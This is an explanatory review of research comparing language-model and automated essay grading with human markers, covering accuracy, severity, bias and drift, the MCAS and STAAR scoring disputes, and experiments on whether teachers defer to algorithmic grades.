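Rhead and colleagues analyzed 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 exams in England. They estimated how likely a student was to receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification, meaning the grade the student would get if every answer received the senior examiners' mark. The probability ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Ofqual has since cited this research to Parliament as evidence that marking is generally good.

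A teacher grading alone is probably less consistent than these examiners, who had a common mark scheme and constant monitoring. The examiners' figures are also for whole qualifications, in which a harsh mark on one answer can offset a generous mark on another. Consistency was usually lower for the separate exam papers.

University marking is also inconsistent. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. In another study, pairs of examiners marked the same exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and the correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

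Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a well-known set of American school essays, each scored by two trained raters. On the four tasks in the study, the two raters' average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale, but the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. Training seems to have made the raters equally severe without making them agree about particular essays. A teacher whose class average matches a colleague's could still disagree with that colleague about many students.

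Graders can agree even less on creative work. *Human or AI?* (Khan, Liow and Ang, 2025) compared scores for ten student posters that mapped a user's experience of a product or service. Depending on the criterion, instructors' scores matched teaching assistants' on 30% to 40% of the posters and GPT-4o's on 20% to 50%. Ten posters are too few to show which was closer to the instructors. But a teacher who saw only the comparison with GPT-4o could easily have blamed the software for a level of disagreement that also existed between people.

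Software can grade more accurately than people. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that automated systems did better than human raters on every measure when scoring essays for a French-language certificate. This fits Dawes's point that a model of a judge usually predicts better than the judge.

### How recent language models compare with human markers

Corsi and colleagues ran one of the most detailed recent comparisons in March 2026. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, without showing the models any marked examples. They used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and the other 608 for the test. The table gives the range across the three models. Marks are out of 100, and a degree class is a band of marks, such as 60 to 69 for an upper second or 70 and above for a First.

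| University | Assignments | Correlation with human marks | Same mark | Same degree class | Average difference, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.58–0.67 | 14–32% | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.34–0.43 | 10–15% | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.43–0.46 | 17–21% | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 |

The correlations at Cambridge are within the range that Corsi and colleagues cite for pairs of human markers, but those at the other two universities are below it. The models were the same at all three, and the prompts differed only in details such as each university's name, criteria and usual spread of grades.

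The mix of strong and weak students explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marks. If markers at one university were less consistent, even an excellent machine would seem less accurate there. The study can't rule this out because each assignment had only one official mark. But it shows that a school should not assume an accuracy figure from elsewhere will hold for its own essays.

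### Severity in recent models

Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure they were almost interchangeable. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. On the American essays, the gap between the most and least severe models was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between the two trained raters. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the highest and lowest of 11 models will be further apart than two people. Measured by standard deviation, which allows for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

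*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three models' grades with 3,041 grades from university instructors. The models' grades correlated with the instructors' about equally well (0.785 to 0.815), but their averages differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 0.55 points lower than the instructors on average, a Qwen model marked 1.28 points higher, and a Gemini model was almost level with them. DeepSeek's severity also varied by topic. It was more than a point stricter than the instructors on software architecture and slightly more lenient on Spring Boot, a programming framework.

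Early models had a reputation for marking too high. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with 37 teachers on 20 German school essays. The best model, OpenAI's o1, correlated at 0.74 with the teachers' overall grades, but it gave an average of 4.41 out of 6, compared with the teachers' 3.65. In the 2026 results, models mostly marked lower than humans. All three of Corsi and colleagues' models marked below the human average at every university, as did 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 on the Brazilian essays. A teacher who learned a few years ago that AI marks too high could now be adjusting its grades in the wrong direction.

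Adjusting for severity removes only part of the disagreement. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far each model was from the human average, then shifted all of its scores by that amount. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. The effect on passing and failing was larger. Before the adjustment, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. The adjustment cut this to 10%, but the share that the model passed and the humans failed rose from 1% to 16%. Judged by the human scores, about a quarter of the students would still have received the wrong result.

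### Marks that bunch in the middle

In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models' marks varied less than human marks. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The models gave about 12 marks too many to assignments with human marks below 50, and about 12 too few to First-class assignments. For assignments in the low 60s, they were off by less than two marks on average. Telling the models not to bunch their marks made none of them more accurate.

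Other comparisons have found similar results. Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that weak essays got inflated marks and strong ones lost marks. It also reports that the two grades for one essay differed by 40 marks out of 100. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave nearly every poster about 4 out of 5 for empathy, while instructors' scores ranged from 2 to 4.5.

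Some of this pattern would appear even if the machine were perfect. Some assignments that a teacher gave a 45 deserved a 50 but had a harsh marker. A machine that correctly gave these a 50 would seem to have added five marks. Similarly, some high marks came from generous markers, and a machine that graded those assignments correctly would seem to have taken marks away.

Sunkavalli avoided this problem with the American essays, which had two human scores each. The study sorted essays into stronger and weaker groups by the first rater's score, then compared the models with the second rater, so the first rater's errors could not create the pattern. The models still bunched their marks on two of the four tasks. They did not on a third, and they spread out their marks more than the second rater did on the fourth, a long narrative. Bunching is therefore real for some kinds of writing, but the 12-mark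 gaps in the British study probably exaggerate it.

Corsi and colleagues also found that measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length and style, together with the student's university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in human marks. Assignments with more complex sentences got higher marks from the models but not from people. The models and the human markers probably applied the rubric differently, and a teacher could recognize this difference in an individual essay. These results don't prove that the human markers were rewarding better thinking, because some of the unexplained variation in their marks must be inconsistency.

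### Differences between groups of students

A machine can agree with human raters on average and still treat some students worse. The testing company ETS had GPT-4o score essays without any marked examples, and the model gave very few 6s, the top score. It gave Asian American students lower scores than human raters did. FutureEd's *From the Field* suggests that the shortage of 6s may explain this, because human raters had given many of these students a 6. An older ETS system had scored Asian students higher than human raters did. By contrast, the French certification study found no bias by language, gender or task in its main set of essays.

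These studies use human scores as the benchmark, so they would miss any bias that the machine and the raters share. They can still show that changing the grader would help some groups and hurt others. A teacher is unlikely to notice such a pattern in a single class, because a few lower grades for students with similar backgrounds could easily happen by chance.

### When the same essay gets a different grade

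A grader who gives the same essay a 5 today and an 8 tomorrow must be wrong at least once, and we can know this without a true grade to compare against. Seßler and colleagues had each model grade every essay ten times. The three OpenAI models were fairly consistent, but two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, had almost no consistency between runs.

More recent models are much steadier under controlled conditions. Corsi and colleagues had their three models mark 165 assignments five times, on a setting that minimizes randomness. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of assignments got the same degree class every time. Stable marks can still be wrong, however, and Sunkavalli found that averaging one model's repeated scores made the result more consistent, but on most tasks it was still less accurate than a second trained rater.

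In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and Li (2026) studied 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course and found that a model's grades drifted away from the human scores when grading continued in one long conversation. If a teacher pastes thirty essays into the same chat, the model may therefore grade the first and last by different standards.

Updates can cause larger changes. Sunkavalli found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. If a school changed versions between terms, its students would appear to be getting worse. If a teacher's grades start to differ from the software's after months of agreement, an update is a more likely cause than a change in the teacher.

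### What the political science trials add

Heinrich and colleagues compared graders without deciding what score each answer deserved. They randomly assigned 3,080 short answers from 271 students to a human instructor or to GPT-4, which graded 88% of them. They tested how well each grader's scores matched the same students' results on other questions, because a good grader should usually give higher scores to students who do well on the others.

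Across all the classes, GPT-4's scores matched the students' other results about as well as the instructors' scores did. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the instructors in two classes and significantly better in one. Students asked for regrades about one percentage point more often when a human had done the grading.

One weakness of the test is that GPT-4 had also graded most of the students' other short answers, so a quirk such as a preference for long sentences could make its scores consistent with each other without making them accurate. Still, GPT-4 did better than a teacher might expect from Corsi and colleagues' results, even though it is a much older model. That may be because it graded short answers instead of full assignments, and because the instructor's graded examples could have shown it how strict the instructor was and how the instructor read the rubric.

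### When a disagreement counts against the tool

A teacher has good reason to blame the tool when they can point to an error that another reader would confirm, such as the 0 out of 7 in Massachusetts or a comment that criticizes a missing conclusion when the essay has one. Teachers also have good reason when the tool gives the same essay different grades or when its reasons contradict the rubric. For example, if the rubric requires a logical order and the tool gave credit for a string of "therefore"s, the teacher is right to override it.

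A difference of a point or two on an open-ended essay is much weaker evidence. Trained examiners often differ by that much, and the teacher's grade also contains some error. If nothing else distinguishes the two grades, the teacher's likely share of the gap depends on how much each grader's errors vary:

teacher's likely error = gap × teacher's error variance ÷ (teacher's error variance + machine's error variance)

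Suppose that the teacher expected an 8 and the software gave a 5, but the school knows that the software marks one point below its agreed standard. Correcting for this severity turns the 5 into a 6 and leaves a gap of 2. If the teacher and the software are equally consistent, the teacher's likely error is 1, and the best estimate of the benchmark grade is 7. If the software's errors have four times the variance of the teacher's, the teacher's likely error is 2 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the best estimate is 7.6. The 8 would be the best estimate only if the teacher made no errors at all. (The formula assumes that the two graders' errors are unrelated and that neither grade was more plausible beforehand.)

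Many schools won't know how severe their software is. If it marks almost every essay a point lower than a teacher does, the teacher can't tell from that gap whether the software is too severe or they are too lenient. A gap mainly on the very best essays gives more reason to suspect the software, since several models have marked strong work down, although the teacher could also be too generous to students they expect to do well.

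Looking only at surprising low grades will make the tool seem harsher than it is. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that the school district in Arlington, Texas, asked people to rescore state tests that a machine had scored, and that 38 campuses received higher ratings in December 2025. The machine may have been too severe, but districts, like the political science students, have little reason to challenge grades that seem too high, and two human scores would also differ on many essays.

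A second opinion from another AI model is of limited use because models can share the same errors. Corsi and colleagues tested three models from different companies, and all three differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with an expected 19% if their errors were unrelated. The models also agreed with one another most at the university where they agreed with the human markers least. Another teacher's opinion is better evidence if they read the essay without seeing either grade. If two colleagues independently give it about an 8, the software's 5 is probably wrong. If they give it a 5 or a 6, the teacher should reconsider the 8 and perhaps some of the other grades in the pile.

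## What do teachers do when the output is not what they expected?

Few teachers can ask a colleague to reread every essay that gets a surprising grade. In the classroom studies, teachers mostly kept using the software but gave its scores little weight in the final grade. They valued it more for comments and practice. School districts have formally disputed thousands of official scores. Some of this looks like algorithm aversion, but teachers have other reasons to reject a grade, and the studies can rarely show which reason applies.

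### What surprises teachers

The simplest surprise is a score that seems too high or too low. Grimes and Warschauer cite a 2007 study by Wang and Brown of placement essays in South Texas, in which two faculty members failed 27.1% of the students and the scoring engine used in MY Access failed 2.8%. At one of the Californian schools that Grimes and Warschauer visited, a teacher sometimes hid the scores until the deadline because honors students could get a 6, the top score, on a first draft and then had no reason to revise.

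A score can also change for the wrong reason. Another honors student in those schools had accidentally left the word "So" at the end of an essay. When he deleted it, his scores dropped from 4s to 3s, and he wanted to put it back. His teacher told him to leave it out and improve another part of the essay, and his scores recovered.

Teachers who use language models report similar problems. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a marine biology teacher who found that the AI had scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. Other teachers complained that the AI took off points for things the rubric didn't mention, or held students to standards beyond their current level. Scoring out of 20 is a mistake, but a complaint about standards may reflect a disagreement over whether the grade should take account of the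 student's progress or only the work.

Sometimes the comments don't fit the score. One eleventh-grade English teacher's students asked why their feedback was so positive when the score was low, and whether the grade was accurate. Both can be justified, but the mismatch gives the teacher something specific to check.

Teachers may also rewrite a comment they believe is correct because it isn't what they wanted. Some of the Californian teachers found the software's longer advice wordy and generic. One teacher in Tian and colleagues' study pasted the AI's feedback into a chat window and asked for a single paragraph "in teacher voice". A math teacher said the tool saved time only if its comments matched how the teacher would have responded, because otherwise the teacher had to redo them.

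### Keeping a tool they knew to be unreliable

Grimes and Warschauer studied MY Access over its first three years of large-scale use in two school districts, from 2004 to 2007. They observed 65 lessons, held 16 interviews with teachers and surveyed 42 teachers in the third year. The software is far behind today's, but few studies have followed a grading tool from its introduction until its use became routine.

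Of the 41 teachers who answered, 14 agreed that the scores were fair and accurate, 16 disagreed and 11 were neutral. But 34 of 41 said the software saved them time, and 30 of 40 said it made students more motivated to write than a word processor did.

The teachers handled doubtful scores mainly by giving them little weight. They said the scores determined 18% of their students' grades on average, and 31 of 38 put the figure at 20% or less. Sixteen of 39 read essays in MY Access as thoroughly as any others. Twelve read them less thoroughly, and 11 checked a few sentences and left most of the review to the software.

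In the district that Grimes and Warschauer call Farrington, the number of essays per student roughly doubled between the first and third years, which would be surprising if seeing errors had simply put teachers off the software. The researchers suggest that training and experience may have made teachers more confident. Some teachers in the other district, Sunrise, did give up during the fourth year, but because of reduced support and an unreliable wireless network.

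One likely reason for this tolerance is that teachers didn't have to accept the scores. Participants in the 2015 experiments had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, but these teachers could let students practice with the software and then grade the essays themselves. The students knew that their teacher would probably override or discount the scores, and took them less seriously than a teacher's grade. *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program* (Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of control as essential to gaining teachers' trust, and recommends that teachers be able to change or override an AI's recommendations before students see them.

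The software's accuracy doesn't explain how much teachers used it, either. Both districts had the same product, but Sunrise's teachers were more positive about it and based more of their grades on its scores, even though their computer network was less reliable. Grimes and Warschauer attribute this to an enthusiastic project director and organized support from other teachers. Sunrise had also agreed to demonstrate the product to the vendor's potential customers, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

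Grimes and Warschauer also describe a case that looks more like algorithm aversion, from a 2008 study by Chen and Cheng of three university English classes in Taiwan. One teacher stopped using MY Access after two assignments because the scoring seemed flawed, while the other two used it all semester. The teachers had each received only an hour of training, compared with at least a day for most of the Californian teachers. But the teacher who stopped may have been right, since none of the 53 students surveyed agreed that the scores were adequate.

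### AI grading in Washington State

Tian and colleagues' study was part of a seven-week trial in spring 2025 of Colleague AI, an online teaching platform built on generative AI. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole trial, so the two papers describe the same teachers. Of the 21 teachers who took part, 19 used the grading feature, on 936 pieces of student work in 33 classrooms. Teachers could write a rubric or have the AI draft one. The AI then scored and commented on each piece, and the teacher reviewed its output before returning their own feedback and grade.

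The AI scored a median of 92.2% of the submitted work. This figure shows only how often someone ran the AI grader, which students could also do, and not how often teachers accepted its scores. Tian and colleagues don't report how many of the scores teachers changed, but they do report that teachers kept the final decision. One engineering teacher compared the tool to a new teaching assistant whose quick first pass was helpful but who didn't decide the grade.

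Teachers generally had a higher opinion of the comments than of the scores. The marine biology teacher found the comments fairly accurate but the scores inconsistent. But of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57% found the comments clear and useful to teachers, students or both, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. One teacher changing their mind would move these figures by about eight percentage points.

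Most of the teachers (57%) had never used AI for grading or feedback before the trial. Liu and colleagues report that teachers who had already used AI in their teaching, or strongly believed in it, tried more activities. Those without such experience typically ran one trial and reported problems. A bad first result may have put them off, as the 2015 experiments would suggest, or they may have been less interested from the start. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right. The teachers were also paid volunteers, and several of the researchers worked for the company behind the platform.

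*AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) found that an AI's scores weren't interchangeable with teachers' grades even though both used the same criteria, and that the AI's feedback was more reliable for some kinds of evidence than for others. The paper recommends using the AI to show teachers where to look more closely and letting them confirm, change or reject what it finds. Recording how often teachers did each of these, and checking that record against a benchmark, would show much more about their reliance on the AI than their opinions can.

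### When the output contradicts what a teacher believes

*Confirmation bias and trust* reports that science teachers who had used several kinds of AI-based tools for schools were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. They also expected AI to be absolutely correct, even in tasks such as grading open-ended questions, which may have no single correct answer.

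The reluctance suggests confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing belief. The expectation of perfection resembles the "perfect automation schema" that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed. A teacher who expects the software to be perfect and treats their own view of the student as the correct answer could be especially hard to satisfy, because they will count every disagreement as a failure.

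Still, prior knowledge of a student is evidence, and using it isn't always a bias. Suppose a student's essays usually deserve about an 8, with a variance of 1, and the software's errors have a variance of 3. If the software gives the next essay a 5, the best estimate before anyone reads the essay is:

(8 × 3 + 5 × 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 7.25

The teacher should lower the score somewhat, but keep it closer to 8 than to 5. Confirmation bias would mean recording an 8 whatever the software gave, or reading the essay only for signs that it deserved one. The science teachers' reluctance could be reasonable or could be confirmation bias, because we can't tell from it how far they should have moved.

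*What Explains Teachers' Trust of AI in Education across Six Countries?* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger survey of teachers' general trust in AI. It covered 508 schoolteachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States between November 2022 and June 2023. The paper defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, since a teacher who adopts a tool will have to deal with any problems it causes.

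Teachers who understood educational AI better and felt more capable of using it saw more benefits in it, had fewer concerns and trusted it more. Trust differed between countries and with teachers' cultural values, but not with age, gender or level of education. These findings give no reason to expect older teachers to resist automated grading more than younger ones.

Viberg and colleagues note that researchers in other fields have described such concerns as algorithm aversion. Their survey doesn't test algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, because it compared different teachers at one time and didn't track whether their trust changed after an error. The link between trust and understanding could also run in either direction. Learning about AI may increase trust, or teachers who already trust AI may be more willing to learn about it.

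### A scoring fault in Massachusetts

Official tests provide better records of disputed scores than classrooms do, because one person has to file a request and another has to answer it. The faulty MCAS scores in Massachusetts came to light in mid-July 2025, when the teacher in Lowell reported them. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, the assistant superintendent gave a 6 to the essay that had received a 0. She also reread two others, whose scores were off by only one and two points.

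The state had released preliminary results so that districts could report problems like this. Its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, had the affected essays rescored, and rechecked the scores of randomly selected batches. The state considered the problem resolved by early August. The roughly 1,400 faulty scores came from 145 districts, an average of about ten each, so a single school would have had little chance of seeing a pattern.

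The state already had a human scorer check 10% of the essays the software scored. If those essays were a random sample, about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores should have been among them. Either the check didn't reveal the fault or nobody acted on it before the preliminary results went out. A few large discrepancies would have been easy to overlook among the thousands of small ones that are normal between two graders. The Lowell teacher had an advantage over the checkers, because a 0 stands out when you know the student and have the essay in front of you.

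### Rescoring in Texas

In Texas, the dispute has been about ordinary scores as well as obvious faults. The Texas Education Agency began using an automated engine in December 2023 to score written answers on STAAR, the state's standardized tests. The engine scores about three quarters of these answers, and people score the rest.

Superintendents soon objected to the number of zeros. NBC DFW reported that between 45% and 50% of students in Dallas, depending on grade, had scored zero on the written answers. But Texas had redesigned the test in 2023, before it introduced the engine, and Defender Network reports that the share of fourth graders with a zero in writing rose from 3% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. The zeros were therefore probably due more to the new test than to the new scoring method. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from one of the state's regional service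 centers, defends the zeros by saying that students had written off-topic answers or hadn't answered the question.

Five districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based partly on these tests, and 28 more joined them. A trial court blocked the ratings, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The state called testing experts who defended the engine, while the districts relied on administrators who found some results hard to explain. One couldn't account for an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science scores. The state's director of assessment pointed out that those students had been in first grade when schools closed in 2020.

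The districts had also shown that many scores went up when people rescored them. The judges replied that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. Their ruling did not establish that the engine was accurate, because they were deciding whether the state's education commissioner had exceeded his legal authority. They found no evidence that he had.

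Meanwhile, districts kept asking for rescores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, gives the number of requests for reading tests in each spring:

| Year | Requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) shows why such requests make sense for a district even if it has no strong opinion about the engine. A rescore can raise a score but never lower it, and the district pays the $50 fee only if the score stays the same. Of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted in 2025, 35% came back higher, so the average cost was about $33 per test. At one high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing, and some no longer had to take a remedial class. The scores also count toward school ratings. Six Arlington schools gained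 a letter grade after the district appealed, according to CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

The success rates of rescoring requests overstate the engine's errors. If a human rescorer agreed with the first score half the time and was otherwise equally likely to go higher or lower, a quarter of requests would succeed even if the first scores were correct on average, because only increases count as successes. Districts also choose which tests to submit, which should raise the rate further.

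The third-grade results from Dallas are harder to dismiss. The district submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% of the students gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Careful selection of tests could explain some of this, but an increase this large and concentrated in one grade is a good reason to look for a common fault.

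The 2026 figures allow a rough comparison between the engine and the human scorers. Texas raised more than 13,300 reading scores that year, about 21% of the requests. The engine had given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given 42%. If the engine had scored three quarters of the answers in the requests, as it did for the tests as a whole, about 16% of its scores in those requests went up, compared with about 35% of the human scores. Nobody has published the actual share, but the engine's scores would have been more likely to rise than the human scores only if they made up less than 58% of the requests. People may also have scored the more difficult answers. The figures therefore don't show that the human scorers were worse, nor do they support the idea that the engine was the main source of error.

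In September 2026, a routine review gave about 27,200 students extra credit, roughly twice as many as the appeals had helped. The Texas Tribune reports that the engine hadn't scored any of the answers involved. They were short typed responses that didn't fit the original scoring rules. The agency's example was a student who typed "ferst" for "first".

Texas has since added more human checking. A new law, House Bill 8, requires automatic hand rescoring of certain reading and language arts tests from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that the agency would start early, with the December 2025 exams, by rescoring the essays of students one point below the next level. This will catch some of the mistakenly low scores that matter most to students. It will do less about scores that are too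 high, including those that lifted a student to the next level only by error.

### Rival explanations

Teachers and districts that reject automated scores may be showing algorithm aversion, but at least five other explanations predict similar behavior. The table gives an observation that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Supporting observation |
|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion, in the narrow sense | After seeing the same error, teachers lose more confidence in the software than in a colleague |
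| Confirmation bias | Teachers accept wrong grades that match their view of a student and reject right ones that don't |
| Greater trust in their own judgment | Teachers move as little toward a colleague's grade as toward the software's |
| Justified doubt | Teachers' changes bring the grades closer to the benchmark |
| Accountability | Teachers reject more grades when they will have to explain them to students or parents |
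| Individual circumstances | Teachers reject fewer grades when they don't know who wrote the essays |

The classroom studies best support the explanation that teachers' doubts were justified, at least for particular complaints. Bias isn't needed to explain why a teacher objected to scores out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. The Californian teacher also had good reason to turn off MY Access's separate scores for organization, mechanics and other traits. Grimes and Warschauer examined 3,317 essays and found that these scores correlated between .89 and .98 with the overall score, so students could learn little from them about which part of their writing to improve.

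Teachers may also rate their own judgment above anyone else's. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' research discounted advice from both people and algorithms. Neither Grimes and Warschauer nor Tian and colleagues compared how teachers treated the software's grades with how they treated a colleague's, so a teacher who ignored the software might have ignored a second human marker too.

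A teacher could reject a grade they believe is right because they have to justify it to others. Grimes and Warschauer saw teachers in the awkward position of explaining scores that students had challenged. In *Trust and explainability as tools for improving automated writing evaluation*, Goldshtein, Chiou and colleagues report that teachers want such software to give evaluations comparable with the teachers' own. A teacher who has to defend a grade to a parent needs reasons that fit what the class was taught, and a score alone doesn't provide them.

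The clearest example comes from an eleventh-grade science teacher in Washington State, who asked students whether they would mind if the AI graded all their work. They all objected. They wanted the teacher to read their work and notice their jokes and emotions, though they liked the idea of using the AI to check it before handing it in. The teacher considered the AI's feedback better than their own. If this teacher keeps grading by hand, someone counting choices would record a preference for the human grader, even though the teacher did not underestimate the software.

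The students' answer also reflects the belief that grading should take account of the individual. This belief is related to the need for personal treatment, which Qin and colleagues found to matter in other tasks. A teacher may know that a student has just changed schools or is writing in a third language. Whether this should affect the grade depends on the purpose of grading, which better software wouldn't settle. Giving the software the same information would help test the explanation, because teachers who object mainly to missing context should then reject fewer of its grades.

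One experiment could test several of these explanations. Teachers would write down the grade they expected an essay to get and then see another grade, which the researchers would attribute at random to software or to a colleague. Half of these grades would match a benchmark. Some essays would be anonymous, and some teachers would know they had to justify their decisions to a parent.

Suppose the teachers expect an 8 and see a 5. If they settle on a 7 whether the 5 is labeled as the software's or a colleague's, they give both sources a weight of one third, and the software has no disadvantage. If they settle on a 7 with the software label but a 6 with the colleague label, they give the colleague a weight of two thirds, and the label matters. But this would show only that teachers prefer a colleague's judgment. To test for algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, the researchers would also have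 to show the teachers an error and measure their confidence before and after it.

### Confidence before and after an error

The main classroom studies don't measure how a teacher's confidence changes after a particular grading mistake. Grimes and Warschauer surveyed teachers in the first and third years, but didn't record their confidence around individual mistakes. Tian and colleagues collected weekly surveys and quoted complaints about specific scores, but didn't report how any one teacher's confidence changed afterwards. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, by Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, comes closer. It examines how teachers' trust in an AI's recommendations changes and how that trust relates to their understanding of the recommendations.

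Some of the distrust in Texas came before there was evidence of how well the engine worked. In April 2024, a policy specialist at the Texas State Teachers Association told The Texas Tribune (2024) that even if the engine worked as intended, "it's not something parents or teachers are going to trust". This predicts algorithm aversion in the broad sense, which doesn't require anyone to have seen a mistake. State officials may not have helped their case by stressing, as reassurance, that the engine, unlike generative AI, doesn't "learn" from one answer to the next. Reich and colleagues found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms can't learn from mistakes.

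Other officials described losing confidence after seeing rescoring results. Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, told The Dallas Morning News that the increases had affected trust in the system: "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." The superintendent in Alpine, a small district in West Texas, said much the same after 37% of the 79 tests she submitted came back higher. Both had seen only corrections in their students' favor, because the agency doesn't lower scores, and nobody had measured their confidence beforehand. Elizalde wanted changes that would give districts and families more confidence in automated scoring, though not necessarily an end to it.

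The assistant superintendent in Lowell had seen a more blatant error than most participants in the 2015 experiments, and she still said AI grading could help schools by giving them results sooner. She doubted whether having people check 10% of the essays was enough for scores that mattered so much.

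## When do teachers let a wrong automated grade stand?

The teacher in Lowell could hardly have missed a 0 on an essay worth a 6. Many wrong grades are less obvious, and a teacher who spots one may still hesitate to overrule it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this by showing teachers a wrong grade that they were told came from either a colleague or an algorithm. Teachers corrected less of the error when they thought an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had marked the work too harshly, but they left much of it in place in both cases.

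### A wrong 5 out of 10

In a short online survey, researchers showed 1,339 working teachers across Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, a checklist marking each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the checklist had four parts correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, it had one part correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.

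Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The main outcome is the distance between that grade and the fair one:

distance = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away in either scenario, and one who followed the checklist would be 0 points away.

| The 5 was | Fair grade | Supposed source | Average distance from fair grade | As a share of the 3-point error |
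|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | Colleague | 1.384 | 46% |
| Too harsh | 8 | Algorithm | 1.584 | 53% |
| Too lenient | 2 | Colleague | 1.930 | 64% |
| Too lenient | 2 | Algorithm | 1.813 | 60% |

When the 5 was too harsh, the algorithm label increased the average distance by 0.200 points. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 0.300, with a margin of error of about 0.20 either way. The 22% in the paper's abstract is 0.300 divided by 1.384, while the unadjusted averages give 14%. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or changed it to an 8, an effect of 0.300 would mean that the label led one extra teacher in ten to keep the 5.

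When the 5 was too lenient, the algorithm label made no detectable difference. The adjusted estimate was −0.108, with a margin of error from −0.627 to 0.412, so the label could have had as large an effect here as it did on harsh grades. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two scenarios when they analyzed them together. The evidence that teachers deferred to harsh algorithmic grades is still stronger than the evidence that they didn't defer to lenient ones.

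The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but the public entry describes a simpler study. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, planned to compare two groups of 300 teachers and measure how close their grades came to the first marker's. The entry doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors. Averaged over both scenarios, the adjusted results suggest that the algorithm label moved teachers' grades only about 0.1 points closer to the 5, which could easily be chance. The main finding therefore depends on separating the two kinds of error. (Part of the entry is not public, so the researchers may have recorded that plan there.)

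### The error that remained under both labels

The algorithm label explains only a small part of the teachers' error. When teachers thought a colleague had marked the work too harshly, their final grades were still off by 1.384 points on average, even though they could have worked out the right grade by counting the correct answers. When they thought an algorithm had marked it, they were off by 1.584 points, so more than four fifths of that error would probably have occurred without the algorithm label.

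Teachers also corrected less of the lenient error than of the harsh one, whichever label they saw. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but teachers removed only 36% to 40% of the lenient error on average. In these results, teachers leaving grades too high was a larger problem than teachers deferring to harsh software.

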